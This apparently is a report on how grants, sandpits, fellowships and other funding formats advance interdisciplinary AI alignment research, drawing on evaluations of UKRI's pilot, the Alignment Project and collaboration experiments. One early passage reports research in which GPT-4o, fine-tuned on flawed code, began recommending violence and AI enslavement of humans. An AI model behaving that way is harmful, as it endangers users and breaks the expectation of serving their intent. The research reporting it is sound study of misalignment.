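# Which collaboration and funding formats produce interdisciplinary progress on AI alignment

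## What would count as interdisciplinary progress on alignment?

AI alignment is the research problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. The work draws on computer science, mathematics, economics, psychology and philosophy. Governments, companies and charities now fund projects that bring these fields together, through grants, prizes, fellowships, residential workshops and purpose-built research organisations. Judging what this funding achieves takes care, because researchers disagree about what alignment is and good researchers often do good work with or without a programme.

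Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues note in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that the definitions of alignment in use are not all compatible. A common one covers an AI's goals, values and behaviour. Scientists do not yet know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so most current work considers only behaviour and treats a system as aligned if it behaves as intended. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes an even narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks its users give it. Reducing a chatbot's factual errors then counts as alignment research.

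### Three kinds of problem

The technical problem is to predict and control what a neural network learns in training. Engineers choose examples rather than writing the network's behaviour line by line, and an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the network does well on those examples. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland et al., 2025) points out that two networks can do equally well on the training examples while computing their answers in different ways. They may then behave differently on new examples.

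*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports a result far from what the researchers expected. They further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. They expected the model to write insecure code, but it also sometimes recommended violence or asserted that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of such questions, while the original model gave none. Similar misbehaviour did not appear when users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, such as for a security class.

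The effect is real but less consistent than the 20 per cent figure suggests. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of the 12 open models they tried. They also note that the rate was 6 per cent on the 48 questions the original team had registered in advance. In five of the seven training runs where the effect appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the coding skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that such a simple fix would work. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

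The social problem is whose preferences a system should follow, and how to collect them. Developers commonly show people pairs of a model's answers and ask which is better. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, then use its scores to train the first. This process is a kind of measurement when the raters agree, but closer to an election when they disagree. Raters do disagree, even about values they seem to share. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people define truthfulness in conflicting ways.

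*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys the consequences of treating the process as a vote. Under idealised conditions, with unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible reward model, the standard method ranks answers by a rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random rival. Suppose 55 of 100 raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival 55 per cent of the time. Answer B beats A only 45 per cent of the time but always beats C, for an average of 72.5 per cent, so B wins even though a majority ranked A first. Many developers first replace each split verdict with the majority's choice. This seemingly minor tidying of the data switches the system to Copeland's rule, which counts majority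 wins in head-to-head contests and ranks A first in this example.

Developers have other options, such as refusing contentious requests, following the median view in some sample of people, or personalising the system to each user. None of these options solves the problem, noted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that a system cannot align equally with everyone.

The conceptual problem is to work out what the central terms mean. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns systems that pursue goals nobody gave them, and testing for this requires knowing what it means to have a goal. Under one formal definition, roughly, a system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that assuming it is optimising for that thing predicts its behaviour well. For example, a mouse that heads steadily for the cheese in a maze counts as wanting cheese, unlike one that wanders at random.

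In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) remove the cheese from the mouse example, which makes every route equally good, so random wandering looks the same as optimal pursuit. The definition includes a rule that no system can be directed towards something it cannot affect, but whether the rule covers a given case depends on how one sets up the model. The goal can also be described at different levels of detail: the mouse may want this cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines goal-directedness by a model's willingness to use abilities it already has, and finds most models less than fully goal-directed. More data would not settle which definition is right, because the two sides disagree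 about what the data would be measuring. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reserves the term "conceptual alignment research" for work of this sort, which neither experiments nor formal methods can check.

### Fields side by side and fields combined

A computer scientist, an economist and a philosopher can share a grant and work on the same corridor, yet each write the paper they would have written alone. *The Drivers of Interdisciplinary Research*, a 2004 chapter by a committee of the US National Academies, classes that as multidisciplinary work, in which each field makes a separate contribution. The committee reserved "interdisciplinary" for research that integrates methods, concepts or theories from two or more fields to answer a question that no single field could. The term has never had a settled meaning. The National Academies' *The Science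 and Practice of Team Science* (2025) allows it to cover work that only juxtaposes ideas from different fields, and warns that loose terminology can affect funding decisions.

The stricter sense is the useful one for a funder. If researchers from different fields only work side by side, the funder could have paid them separately and received the same papers. Only a result that combines their fields requires bringing them together, so only such a result can justify the cost.

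The Borda finding passes this test. It required machine learning to discover that a standard training method contains a voting rule, and voting theory to recognise the rule and know its faults. One fault is that adding near-copies of a candidate can change who wins under Borda's rule. Language models produce near-copies all the time, as paraphrases of the same answer, so voting theorists have since had to define what it would mean for a learned reward to be robust to approximate copies.

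Nelles, Papazoglou and Tuckerman (2026) evaluated a scheme run by UK Research and Innovation, the main British public research funder. Their *Cross research council responsive mode pilot scheme evaluation final report* recommends that assessors ask how the disciplines in a proposal integrate and what each of them gains. The first question seems right for alignment. Requiring every discipline to gain is probably too strict, because alignment would still benefit from a theorem borrowed from economics even if economics gained nothing.

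### The formats and the obstacles they address

Fields fail to combine for fairly ordinary reasons, and each format for organising or paying for research addresses one or two of them.

When the obstacle is money, funders usually run an open grant call, in which they invite proposals on a theme and pay for the best. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects this way in its first round. A call works best when the right people already know one another and understand the problem well enough to write a proposal.

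A sandpit is a residential workshop of several days for researchers from different fields who have not met. They form teams and compete for money that the funder has set aside for the event, which gives them a reason to agree on a joint plan before they go home.

Fellowships help researchers who lack the skills for alignment work. A fellowship pays a person rather than a project for a fixed period of research, usually with a mentor. It suits a physicist or philosopher who could contribute to alignment but does not know its methods or open questions.

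A challenge prize creates an incentive by offering a reward to whoever solves a stated problem first or best. Someone with no record in the field can win. The funder pays only for success, so entrants bear the cost of failed attempts.

Some useful work isn't any existing group's responsibility. A hundred groups might use a shared dataset, but building it could take years of engineering under a single plan and earn an academic little credit. The main obstacle to such work is poor coordination between groups, followed closely by poor incentives. A focused research organisation (FRO) is a time-limited non-profit, run like a start-up, that builds one tool, dataset or method of this kind for public use.

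Coordination can also fail inside a team. Team-science interventions are measures to help a research team work together, such as training, a written agreement about credit and duties, or a structured discussion of what each member means by a word like "preference". They apply once the team has its members and funding.

A funder who misjudges what is blocking progress can run a format well and still get little from it. For example, more grant money does not help an economist who has never met anyone who trains language models.

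### From a meeting to progress

Every format begins with activity, such as meeting, attending events or receiving money. Activity may lead to an output, such as a paper, a dataset or a piece of software. Progress occurs when someone outside the project can do or know something they could not before. For example, a voting theorist and an engineer meeting at a workshop is activity, and a theorem they prove about reward models is an output. Progress comes when a developer elsewhere uses the theorem to work out which voting rule a training method applies, and deliberately chooses a different rule.

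Progress can stall at any step from attendance to publication to work that others can use, and the early steps are easier to measure. A funder knows within days who attended and within a year or two what they published, but may need much longer to find out whether anyone else could use it.

The last link also differs by kind of problem. For technical problems, a fairly clean test is whether a finding holds up when other researchers try it on other systems. The insecure-code experiment did well on this test because other groups could repeat it, find its limits and try remedies, even though the follow-up showed that the result was more limited than it first appeared. For social problems, progress might be a procedure that developers can run to collect people's preferences and whose properties are known. Collective constitutional AI gathers principles for a model's behaviour from the public,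 but *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) points out that it offers no formal guarantees, so it only partly meets this standard.

Conceptual progress is the hardest to recognise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment research contains many tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which people make systematic errors. If so, expert agreement is weaker evidence of progress here than elsewhere. A negative result can still count as progress. If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, nobody should base a safety decision on a single goal-directedness score, and people who might have done so now have a reason not to.

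### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a fellowship receives 500 applications and accepts 100 people. Two years later, 60 of the fellows and 80 of the 400 rejected applicants work on alignment. The organisers could report a success rate of 60 per cent, or an advantage of 40 percentage points over the rejected applicants.

Both figures overstate what the programme achieved, because it chose the most able and most committed applicants. Suppose that 45 of the 100 fellows would have gone into alignment without it. The counterfactual effect, the difference between the outcomes with and without the programme, is then 15 people. The other 25 points of the apparent advantage are a selection effect, which comes from whom the programme picked rather than what it did for them. At £30,000 a fellow, each additional researcher cost £200,000, compared with £50,000 using the naive count of 60.

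Nobody can observe the 45. Evaluators have to estimate it, and their methods differ a good deal in how far one should trust them.

A randomised trial gives the strongest evidence of whether a format works. The funder chooses by lottery among applicants who are all good enough. With enough applicants, those selected and those rejected start out alike, so the rejected group shows what would have happened to the selected group if they had not been chosen.

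A programme that ranks its applicants can also compare those just above the cut-off with the near-miss applicants just below it, who should differ very little. The result applies only to people near the cut-off, but this matters little to a funder considering adding places. Small samples are a bigger problem, because with ten people on each side, one person's change of career moves the result by ten percentage points.

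In a matched comparison, the evaluator looks for people outside the programme who resemble the participants in field, seniority and publication record. This can account for recorded differences but not for motivation, which is a large part of why people apply to move into a new field.

Participants' own reports are the weakest evidence that a format caused progress. People who enjoyed a workshop, and may want another grant, are poor judges of what they would have done if they had not attended. They are still worth asking, because often only they know who introduced them to a co-author or where an idea came from.

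This ranking rates only how strongly evidence supports a causal claim. A randomised trial that counts joint papers gives strong evidence about outputs, but it does not show whether anyone outside the project could use them.

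## Can open grant calls bring other disciplines into alignment?

Open grant calls are the usual way to fund research, so they are the baseline for every other format. Sandpits and prizes are harder to organise, so they are worth the extra effort only if they produce something an open call would not.

How well an open call handles interdisciplinary proposals depends heavily on its reviewers. An economist and a machine-learning researcher who apply together need approval from reviewers who mostly know one field or the other. Researchers have long complained that such proposals win support from neither field.

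### Do reviewers mark down mixed proposals?

Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, tested the complaint that interdisciplinary proposals are less likely to be funded. They used all 18,476 proposals that the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme received over five years. The programme runs a single yearly competition covering all academic fields. Applicants choose from a tree of 1,238 subject codes and give each chosen code a percentage weight. The researchers scored the proposals with a measure that ecologists use for biodiversity, which is high when species are distantly related and evenly represented. A proposal in a single field scores 0, and an even split between the most distant fields scores 1. A proposal from biologists and artists therefore scores higher than one from biochemists and geneticists.

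Proposals that spread across more distant fields did worse. In the fitted model, a proposal with score *d* has this chance of funding:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403d))

That gives 20.5 per cent for a single-field proposal and 14.7 per cent for the most mixed, a fall of a little over a quarter. The pattern held in nearly every field and after adjusting for the year, the type of institution and the number of investigators. Larger teams did slightly better, so the penalty seems to come from mixing subjects rather than adding people.

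Bromham and colleagues do not settle what causes this correlation. Reviewers may be biased, but interdisciplinary proposals may also be weaker on average because they are harder to plan and explain. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, Bammer emphasizes the role of reviewing, arguing that specialists may be poorly equipped to judge how a proposal will integrate its fields.

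*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) found that reviewers at an American medical school gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work, which suggests that unfamiliarity is not the whole problem. The team recruited 142 of the school's researchers to review 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, without knowing who had written them. The team then measured how close each proposal was to the reviewer's work by comparing its subject keywords with those of the reviewer's own papers.

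The most distant reviewers scored proposals about one point higher than the closest reviewers did. Reviewers who had never published on the disease gave 0.37 points more than those who had. Reviewers were assigned at random, so distance itself caused the difference, probably because experts notice more faults. Ranking the proposals by their closest reviewers' scores moved them by 32 places on average. If distance were the only factor, an interdisciplinary proposal should score fairly well, since most of its reviewers will be unfamiliar with part of it.

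Novelty is a likelier cause of the penalty. Boudreau and colleagues measured it as the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A proposal combining distant fields would likely have many such pairs. The most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points below the least novel. Nearly all of the drop came from the most novel fifth, and among the least novel proposals, slightly more novelty raised scores. *Evaluating Novelty* (2017), on how panels choose research and development projects, likewise argues that some novelty helps a project get funded but too much hurts its chances.

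The novelty result is much less certain than the distance result. Nobody can assign novelty to a proposal at random, so the estimate relies on controls for the applicant's record and the proposal's topic and format. Those controls were available for only a third of the scores. Without them, the gap shrinks to a quarter of a point, which could easily be chance. Very novel proposals may also be worse investments, in which case the reviewers were right to score them lower.

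### UKRI's attempt to train the reviewers

A funder that suspects its reviewers are the problem can change them. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) did so in a £65 million pilot that opened in May 2023. UKRI is made up of research councils that mostly cover separate groups of disciplines. Its usual rules require one council to account for at least 51 per cent of a project. The pilot took only projects that spanned two or more councils, including those that didn't clearly belong to any one council. *Evaluation of the Cross Research Council Responsive Mode Pilot Scheme* (Davé, Nielsen and colleagues, including Nelles, Papazoglou and Tuckerman, 2026) evaluates the pilot in full.

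UKRI picked about 300 assessors from more than 1,300 volunteers and trained them to recognise research that integrates its fields. Three assessors read each proposal. For full applications, they agreed on a single set of questions, so the applicant didn't have to satisfy contradictory demands from different disciplines. A panel then discussed the proposal until it settled on a score. Scores after discussion were more spread out than the averages of the assessors' individual scores, so the discussions helped separate the strong proposals from the merely good ones.

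The panels sorted proposals into bands of similar quality. In the first round, UKRI funded every proposal in the top band. The next band held 27 proposals, but the remaining money covered only 18, so UKRI chose those by lottery.

The pilot funded 68 projects across two rounds, on subjects from early warnings of climate tipping points to robots that deliver cancer drugs. The evaluators measured how mixed the projects were with a concentration index, which adds up the squared shares of each field in a project. A project in one field scores 1, and one split evenly between four fields scores 0.25. The pilot's awards averaged 0.31 in the first round and 0.29 in the second. Projects funded through UKRI's ordinary arrangement for work across councils were much more concentrated, averaging 0.44.

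However, the Physics of Life programme averaged 0.30 without any of these features. It only asked for projects that combined physics with biology. The comparison is small, with only 25 projects, but it suggests that a funder who already knows which fields to combine can get an equally broad mix by naming them. The index also doesn't distinguish between projects that integrate fields and projects that merely include them, although a text-based measure, covered in a later section, points towards more integration in the funded proposals.

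The evidence on novelty is weaker. Compared with similar projects from the other programmes, first-round applications had about 1.6 times the odds of counting as highly novel, and second-round applications had 2.3 times the odds. But the comparison includes all the pilot's applications, most of which were rejected, and only funded projects from the other programmes. It shows that the pilot attracted unusual ideas, but provides little evidence about whether the panels chose them.

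In the second round, panels judged that 96 short proposals clearly fit the scheme's idea of interdisciplinary research, but still rejected 38 of them. In 37 of those cases, they doubted that the proposed approach would work. These assessors had training in interdisciplinary research and reason to favour it. Part of the lower success rate of interdisciplinary proposals in Australia may therefore reflect real weaknesses in method, which better reviewing won't fix.

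In the first round, about half of the short proposals scored in the bottom band. Panels reported that many of them applied a tool such as AI to another discipline without integrating the two. Alignment funders should expect the same problem in reverse, with proposals that add a philosopher or an economist to a machine-learning project without changing the project.

The pilot's counterfactual effect is hard to estimate. The evaluators asked 782 applicants what they would have done without it. About 70 per cent said they would have sent a version of the proposal to another scheme or funder, and 23 per cent said they would have waited for another opportunity. Many of those who would have applied elsewhere might have failed, or had to cut the interdisciplinary part to fit. Some research councils said they would not have funded quite a few of the winners through their usual routes. Both groups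 had a stake in the answer, though the councils had less reason than the applicants to praise the pilot.

It is too early to judge the quality of the research. First-round projects run until as late as February 2027 and the last awards until July 2028, and Davé and colleagues accept that a final judgement has to wait until then. A separate study of the funded projects is under way. UKRI has already decided not to continue the scheme in its current form.

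### The Alignment Project's attempt to coach the applicants

UKRI had trained its reviewers, whereas the UK AI Security Institute put its effort into helping applicants to the Alignment Project, which opened on 30 July 2025. The Institute gives the steps in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*.

Applicants had six weeks to submit a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned outputs and 200 on the budget. Assessors asked whether the proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. The guidance encouraged collaboration between disciplines, where applicable, under the heading of innovation, but did not make it a separate criterion, so a team made up entirely of economists could win.

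The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, of which the Institute shortlisted 101. The Institute planned for each shortlisted applicant to spend four weeks improving the proposal with a research sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the proposals, and 60 projects received funding. The separate panel is sensible because someone who has spent a month improving a proposal is a poor judge of it.

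| | UKRI pilot, round 1 | UKRI pilot, round 2 | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 979 | 576 | over 800 |
| Invited to apply in full | 175 | 100 | 101 |
| Funded | 36 | 32 | 60 |
| Funded, as a share of applications | 3.7% | 5.6% | about 7.5% |
| Funded, as a share of those invited | 21% | 32% | 59% |

The UKRI figure for round 2 makes the scheme look better than it was, because universities had already cut 1,060 internal bids to 576. The Alignment Project's total of £27 million averages £450,000 a project, within the usual range of £50,000 to £1 million. If each expression of interest took two working days, 800 of them took about seven years of researchers' time, most of it spent on proposals that weren't funded.

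The fund began with a little over £15 million, enough for about 33 projects of average size. Later contributions nearly doubled it. The largest contribution that the Institute has itemised, £5.6 million, came from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company had no influence on the selection and that its money extended funding to more proposals that had already passed review. Reviewers had evidently found more work worth funding than the original budget could cover, so money was the obstacle at that point.

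The first stage may have kept some newcomers out. It eliminated about seven in eight applicants on the basis of 1,200 words, before any sponsor had helped them. Someone who already works on alignment can write those words easily, but a physicist or economist has to work out alone which problems the field considers open and how to describe them. If the medical-school result carries over, alignment specialists will also be hardest on the part of a proposal they know best, which is the part a newcomer is most likely to get wrong. Four weeks with a sponsor is a good remedy, but most of the newcomers who needed it may already have been eliminated by then. Coaching 800 teams for a month would be impossible, but a few open question-and-answer sessions with alignment researchers before the deadline would take little time. The Institute's single information webinar was a small step in that direction.

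### What the money brought in

Two of the awards illustrate what other fields might contribute. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues work on mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people pursuing their own interests still produce the outcome the rule-maker wants. In one well-known auction format, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the item is worth to them. Bergemann and Morris also study information design, which concerns who should learn what.

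One strand of their project models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what trade-offs result. The other concerns memory, because a developer can decide what an AI agent remembers from one task to the next. Economists studying people never had this means of control (an auctioneer can't make a bidder forget last week's prices), so the theory has to change to accommodate it. As proposed, this is interdisciplinary in the strict sense. The main doubt is whether the theory's assumptions hold, since incentives steer an agent predictably only if it has fairly stable goals, which today's AI systems may lack.

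Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are using physics to address a problem from the previous section, which is that engineers can't readily predict which of several equally successful networks training will produce. Ordinary training is a bit like a ball that rolls downhill and loses energy to friction until it settles in a valley. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball keeps its energy and goes on moving. Its position then follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate how likely it is to end up in each region.

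The grant pays for tests at a meaningful scale. Silverstein and Ganguli will also examine whether prediction gives any control over training, such as steering it away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones. This part is harder, because knowing the odds of landing in each valley helps with alignment only if someone can tell which valleys contain the well-behaved networks.

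Both awards went to established researchers, and Silverstein's method existed before the grant. Another went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which was already designing AI systems to be safe. The call may have turned these people towards new alignment questions or paid for work they would have done anyway. The AI Security Institute lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields it funded. Its announcement doesn't include how many of the 60 teams were new to alignment, or how many combined two fields in one project. Those two numbers would be much more useful for judging the call than the count of 42 countries.

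The published figures show that the call reached widely. Hundreds of institutions applied, and reviewers thought at least 60 proposals deserved funding. Neither the announcement nor the programme's main page reports any findings from the grants. Grantees must submit a final report, which the Alignment Project team will check against the outcomes agreed at the start. The guidance doesn't mention any later check on whether anyone else could use the results.

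### How much can one round do?

When the UK AI Security Institute named the 60 projects, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. By August 2026, according to the programme's site, a similar programme was unlikely that year, though the Institute still expected to offer other academic grants. Some of the project's staff have since moved to Resolution, which the section on focused research organisations covers. The Institute's other schemes have been smaller or had a different focus. Its *Grants* page describes a Challenge Fund for AI safety and security that offers at most £200,000 a project, and an earlier programme that paid for 20 projects on society's resilience to AI risks.

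A single funding round may be enough for people who already have an idea and are ready to start, such as a mathematician with a relevant theorem half finished. It does much less for someone who would need a year of study before they could write a good proposal, because spending that year is risky unless another call is likely to follow. Grants can also be too short. Many of UKRI's applicants thought two years was too little time to build a real collaboration between fields.

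UKRI's second round suggests some benefits of repeating a call. UKRI could use real examples from the first round in its guidance and training, and some universities paired new applicants with colleagues who had been through it. Applicants could resubmit proposals that had lost only in the lottery. Assessors generally found the second-round applications better and closer to the scheme's aims, though a few also found them more cautious, perhaps because universities had begun to put forward safer proposals. On balance, repeating calls looks worthwhile for alignment, where newcomers have a lot to learn about what counts as a useful question.

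The Alignment Project turned down about 740 applications. Most of those teams had done little work on their proposals, but 41 had reached the shortlist, which was meant to come with a month of expert help. Passing their proposals to other funders, with the applicants' consent, would take almost no effort. The Institute should also track what these teams do next, because they are the closest thing it has to a comparison group. If most of the economists and physicists among them are working on alignment in two years anyway, the call will have changed less than one would infer from its numbers.

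## Do sandpits and other structured meetings start research that would not have happened otherwise?

Open calls mostly fund existing teams, while structured meetings, which range from an evening of posters to a five-day sandpit, are meant to form new ones. These meetings are hard to evaluate because the people who sign up are usually already looking for partners and might have found them anyway.

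### Ninety minutes in the same room

The strongest evidence comes from a randomised experiment at Harvard Medical School, reported in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues worked with the school's administrators to redesign a real competition, which offered up to $800,000 for new clinical uses of medical imaging. (Kevin Boudreau was also first author of the study of reviewers in the previous section.) The subject suited a test of mixed teams because progress in imaging needs people who understand the scanners and people who understand the diseases, and few researchers know both.

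Everyone who wanted to apply had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The team randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of about 30 to 40 people. Each participant had a poster that answered three questions: what they wanted to find out, why it mattered and what they needed to succeed. Half the room stood by their posters for 45 minutes while the other half walked around, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with every participant's poster and contact details, so people in different rooms had the same written information about one another as people who had shared a room, and lacked only the chance to meet at the event.

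Applications were due about five weeks later and needed at least two people. Of about 20,000 pairs who attended on the same night but in different rooms, 33 (0.16 per cent) applied together. Of about 6,700 pairs who shared a room, 19 (0.28 per cent) did. At the lower rate, the pairs who shared a room would have produced about 11 joint applications, so the sessions added roughly eight. The result is shaky because the numbers are so small. If the sessions had no effect, a gap this wide would still appear by chance 5 to 10 per cent of the time.

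A typical sandpit has about 25 participants, or 300 possible pairs (25 × 24 / 2). At the Harvard rates, those pairs would submit on average about 0.5 joint applications without a session and 0.8 with one. An organiser would therefore have to run about three sessions to get one extra joint application.

The meetings produced few extra pairs, but they also took little time. Four hundred people spent 90 minutes each, or about 600 hours in total, which is 75 hours for each extra pair. A five-day sandpit takes roughly 1,000 hours of its participants' time, so it would need about 13 extra pairs to do as well. It could produce that many, since a single team of five contains ten pairs.

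Most applicants applied with people they already knew. Of the 224 applications, 148 included only one person who had attended the events. Having published together before raised a pair's chance of applying together by more than 11 percentage points, which is roughly a hundred times the effect of being in the same room.

Sharing a room detectably increased joint applications only between people in the same clinical area. For two people in the same area, such as two neurologists, it raised the chance of applying together from 0.35 to 0.94 per cent. For two people in different areas, the chance was about 0.14 per cent whether or not they had shared a room.

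The results for pairs of imaging specialists and clinicians look more encouraging. About 0.16 per cent of these pairs applied together after sitting in different rooms, compared with 0.27 per cent after sharing one, which is close to the rise for everyone else. The sessions may therefore have worked best for people who studied the same diseases, even if they used different methods, but this is tentative because it rests on 25 pairs.

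### Six years later

A joint application is only an early step towards research. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) tracked the same participants' publications from 2013 to 2018. At the events, the participants had worn electronic badges that recorded when two people faced each other at close range for at least a minute. About a quarter of the badges failed, which left 306 people and 15,817 pairs who had attended on the same night.

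On average, sharing a room made no difference to how many papers a pair later wrote together. Lane and colleagues then divided the pairs by how much their clinical areas overlapped:

| Overlap in clinical area | Share of pairs | Estimated effect of a conversation on joint papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | no clear change |
| Partial | 1.9% | 1.2 more |
| Complete | 12.6% | 1.0 fewer |

Partial overlap means, for example, that one person's project concerned neurology and the other's spanned neurology and endocrinology.

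People choose whom to talk to, so comparing pairs who talked with pairs who didn't would mix the effect of the conversation with the reasons for having it. Lane and colleagues therefore started from the random room assignments. Sharing a room raised the number of joint papers by about 0.2 for pairs with partial overlap and lowered it by about 0.13 for pairs in the same field. But it led only about one extra pair in eight to have a recorded conversation. If conversations account for this whole effect, the effect on each pair that talked must be several times larger, which is why the estimate rises from 0.2 to 1.2.

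That makes the headline figure fragile. Only about 300 pairs had partial overlap, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the extra papers runs from -0.2 to 2.6, so the true effect could be nothing. The scaling also produces some impossible numbers. In the fitted model, two people in the same field who don't talk go on to cite each other's work 0.9 times, and two who do talk cite each other -2.2 times. The direction may be right, but nobody should plan around the size. (The paper's summary puts this as citing each other "between three and seven times less", but the figures are differences in the number of citations and not ratios.)

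A separate result on research topics is more reliable, because it divides the pairs into three groups of nearly equal size. The US National Library of Medicine labels medical papers with standard subject headings. Lane and colleagues measured the share of each person's later headings that their partner had used before the event but they had not. For pairs that started with between 3 and 11 headings in common, a conversation raised this share from 4.1 to 7.7 per cent, or about six new headings each. Pairs with fewer or more headings in common showed no clear change.

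Both results may arise because two people need some common ground to follow each other and to notice that an unfamiliar idea is useful, but if they have too much in common, they have little to teach each other and compete for the same grants and discoveries. Lane and colleagues suggest that this competition is why people in the same field cited each other less after talking, although we can't determine people's motives from publication records.

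For alignment, a voting theorist and an engineer who trains reward models would be a promising pair, since both work on combining people's preferences. Two such engineers probably have too much in common, while the voting theorist probably shares too little with a chip designer.

The two Harvard papers seem to disagree about people in the same field, who applied together more often after meeting but did not publish more together. Lane and colleagues attribute this to the deadline. People with a few weeks to write a proposal choose a partner whose work they already understand, while less similar partners need longer to find a shared project. If so, a funder who judges a meeting by the applications that follow within weeks will favour the least interdisciplinary teams.

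### Three days and a pot of money

A longer event should do better than an evening poster session. Participants have time to learn each other's jargon, and if the funder has set money aside for teams that form there, participants also have a reason to look for partners.

The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, an American non-profit funder, runs three-day conferences of this kind called Scialogs. Each brings together about 50 early-career scientists and about ten senior ones. The organisers assign them to discussion groups of about ten and to smaller groups of three or four. At the end, participants form teams of two to four and write proposals, and the funder supports five to eight of the proposals.

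Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues (2021), in *Catalyzing collaborations*, studied four Scialogs on subjects from batteries to astrophysics. Between 3.5 and 6.3 per cent of the possible pairs of participants wrote a proposal together. At those rates, 25 people would form 10 to 19 pairs, compared with 0.8 at Harvard. Much of that gap probably arose because Scialog's rules required participants to find partners at the event, whereas Harvard applicants could bring in colleagues who had never attended, and most did.

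The more informative part of the study examines how one Scialog assigned people to groups. The organisers had used a computer program, which produced many plans that were about equally good. Zajdela and colleagues took 2,500 plans that the organisers could have used and calculated how much time the eventual collaborators would have spent together under each. The actual plan had given them more time together than over 99 per cent of the alternatives, which would be unlikely if time together didn't affect who collaborated.

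The effect was large. Among people who did not know each other beforehand, about 13 per cent of pairs who shared a small group went on to write a proposal together, compared with under 2 per cent of pairs who didn't share one but would have under another seating plan. Three of the study's six authors worked for the funder, but they had little room to make the event look better than it was, because the comparison is based on the seating plan.

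The comparison is nearly as good as random assignment, but it shows only that seating affected who worked with whom, not whether the event increased the total amount of collaboration. At three of the four events, at least nine in ten participants joined a proposal, so someone who hadn't sat with one future partner would probably have teamed up with somebody else. *The Science of Scialog* (2022), from the funder, Research Corporation for Science Advancement, claims only that well-designed interactions can help scientists form collaborations, which seems fair. Zajdela and colleagues also found that neither time together nor prior acquaintance affected which proposals won.

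Funders who want to combine particular fields can still benefit from choosing who works with whom, and small groups appear to be the most effective way to do this. *Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) examined the 52 teams of three that formed at the same four events, out of about 114,000 possible trios. Around 30 minutes together in a group of three was associated with 22 times the odds of forming a team. When only two of the three had met, the same amount of contact was associated with 2.4 times the odds. The paper does not present this as causal, and teams of three are rare enough that the exact multiples could easily be off. But an organiser who wants a philosopher, an economist and an engineer to write a proposal together should probably put all three at one table rather than rely on separate introductions.

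### Inside a sandpit

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), now part of UKRI, invented the sandpit in 2003, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) ran its first in 2009 under the name Ideas Lab, according to CRA's *Ideas Lab* (2014), an article by a company that helped with the early design. NSF was still using the format in 2023, when it invited applications for an Ideas Lab on personalised learning in engineering (NSF, *Ideas Lab*, 2023).

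EPSRC's *Sandpits* describes the procedure. About six months before the meeting, the council appoints a director, who helps recruit expert mentors. The director and mentors cannot receive any of the funding, so they can act as referees. Professional facilitators run the activities. The organisers choose 20 to 30 participants for their ability to work in a team, explain their research to outsiders and think of original ideas. Applicants don't need to know anything about the problem, which makes a sandpit much more open to newcomers than a call that asks for 500 words on the problem.

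Marian Scott of the University of Glasgow attended a week-long sandpit on water, energy and food in January 2015 and described it in *The Sandpit Experience* (Scott, 2015). The application form asked more about teamwork and experience of interdisciplinary research than about specialist knowledge, and psychologists helped select the participants. Most of the others were strangers to Scott.

Participants spent the first few days on group exercises, some unrelated to the topic. EPSRC says this stage lets them agree on a common language and map the problem, with help from people who deal with it in practice. From Thursday, teams pitched their ideas several times and revised them in response to criticism. They then submitted a short document, and a large panel interviewed them on Friday morning. The organisers announced the winners that afternoon. Scott's team still had to write and cost a full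 proposal, which led to a £1.4 million project with seven partner organisations.

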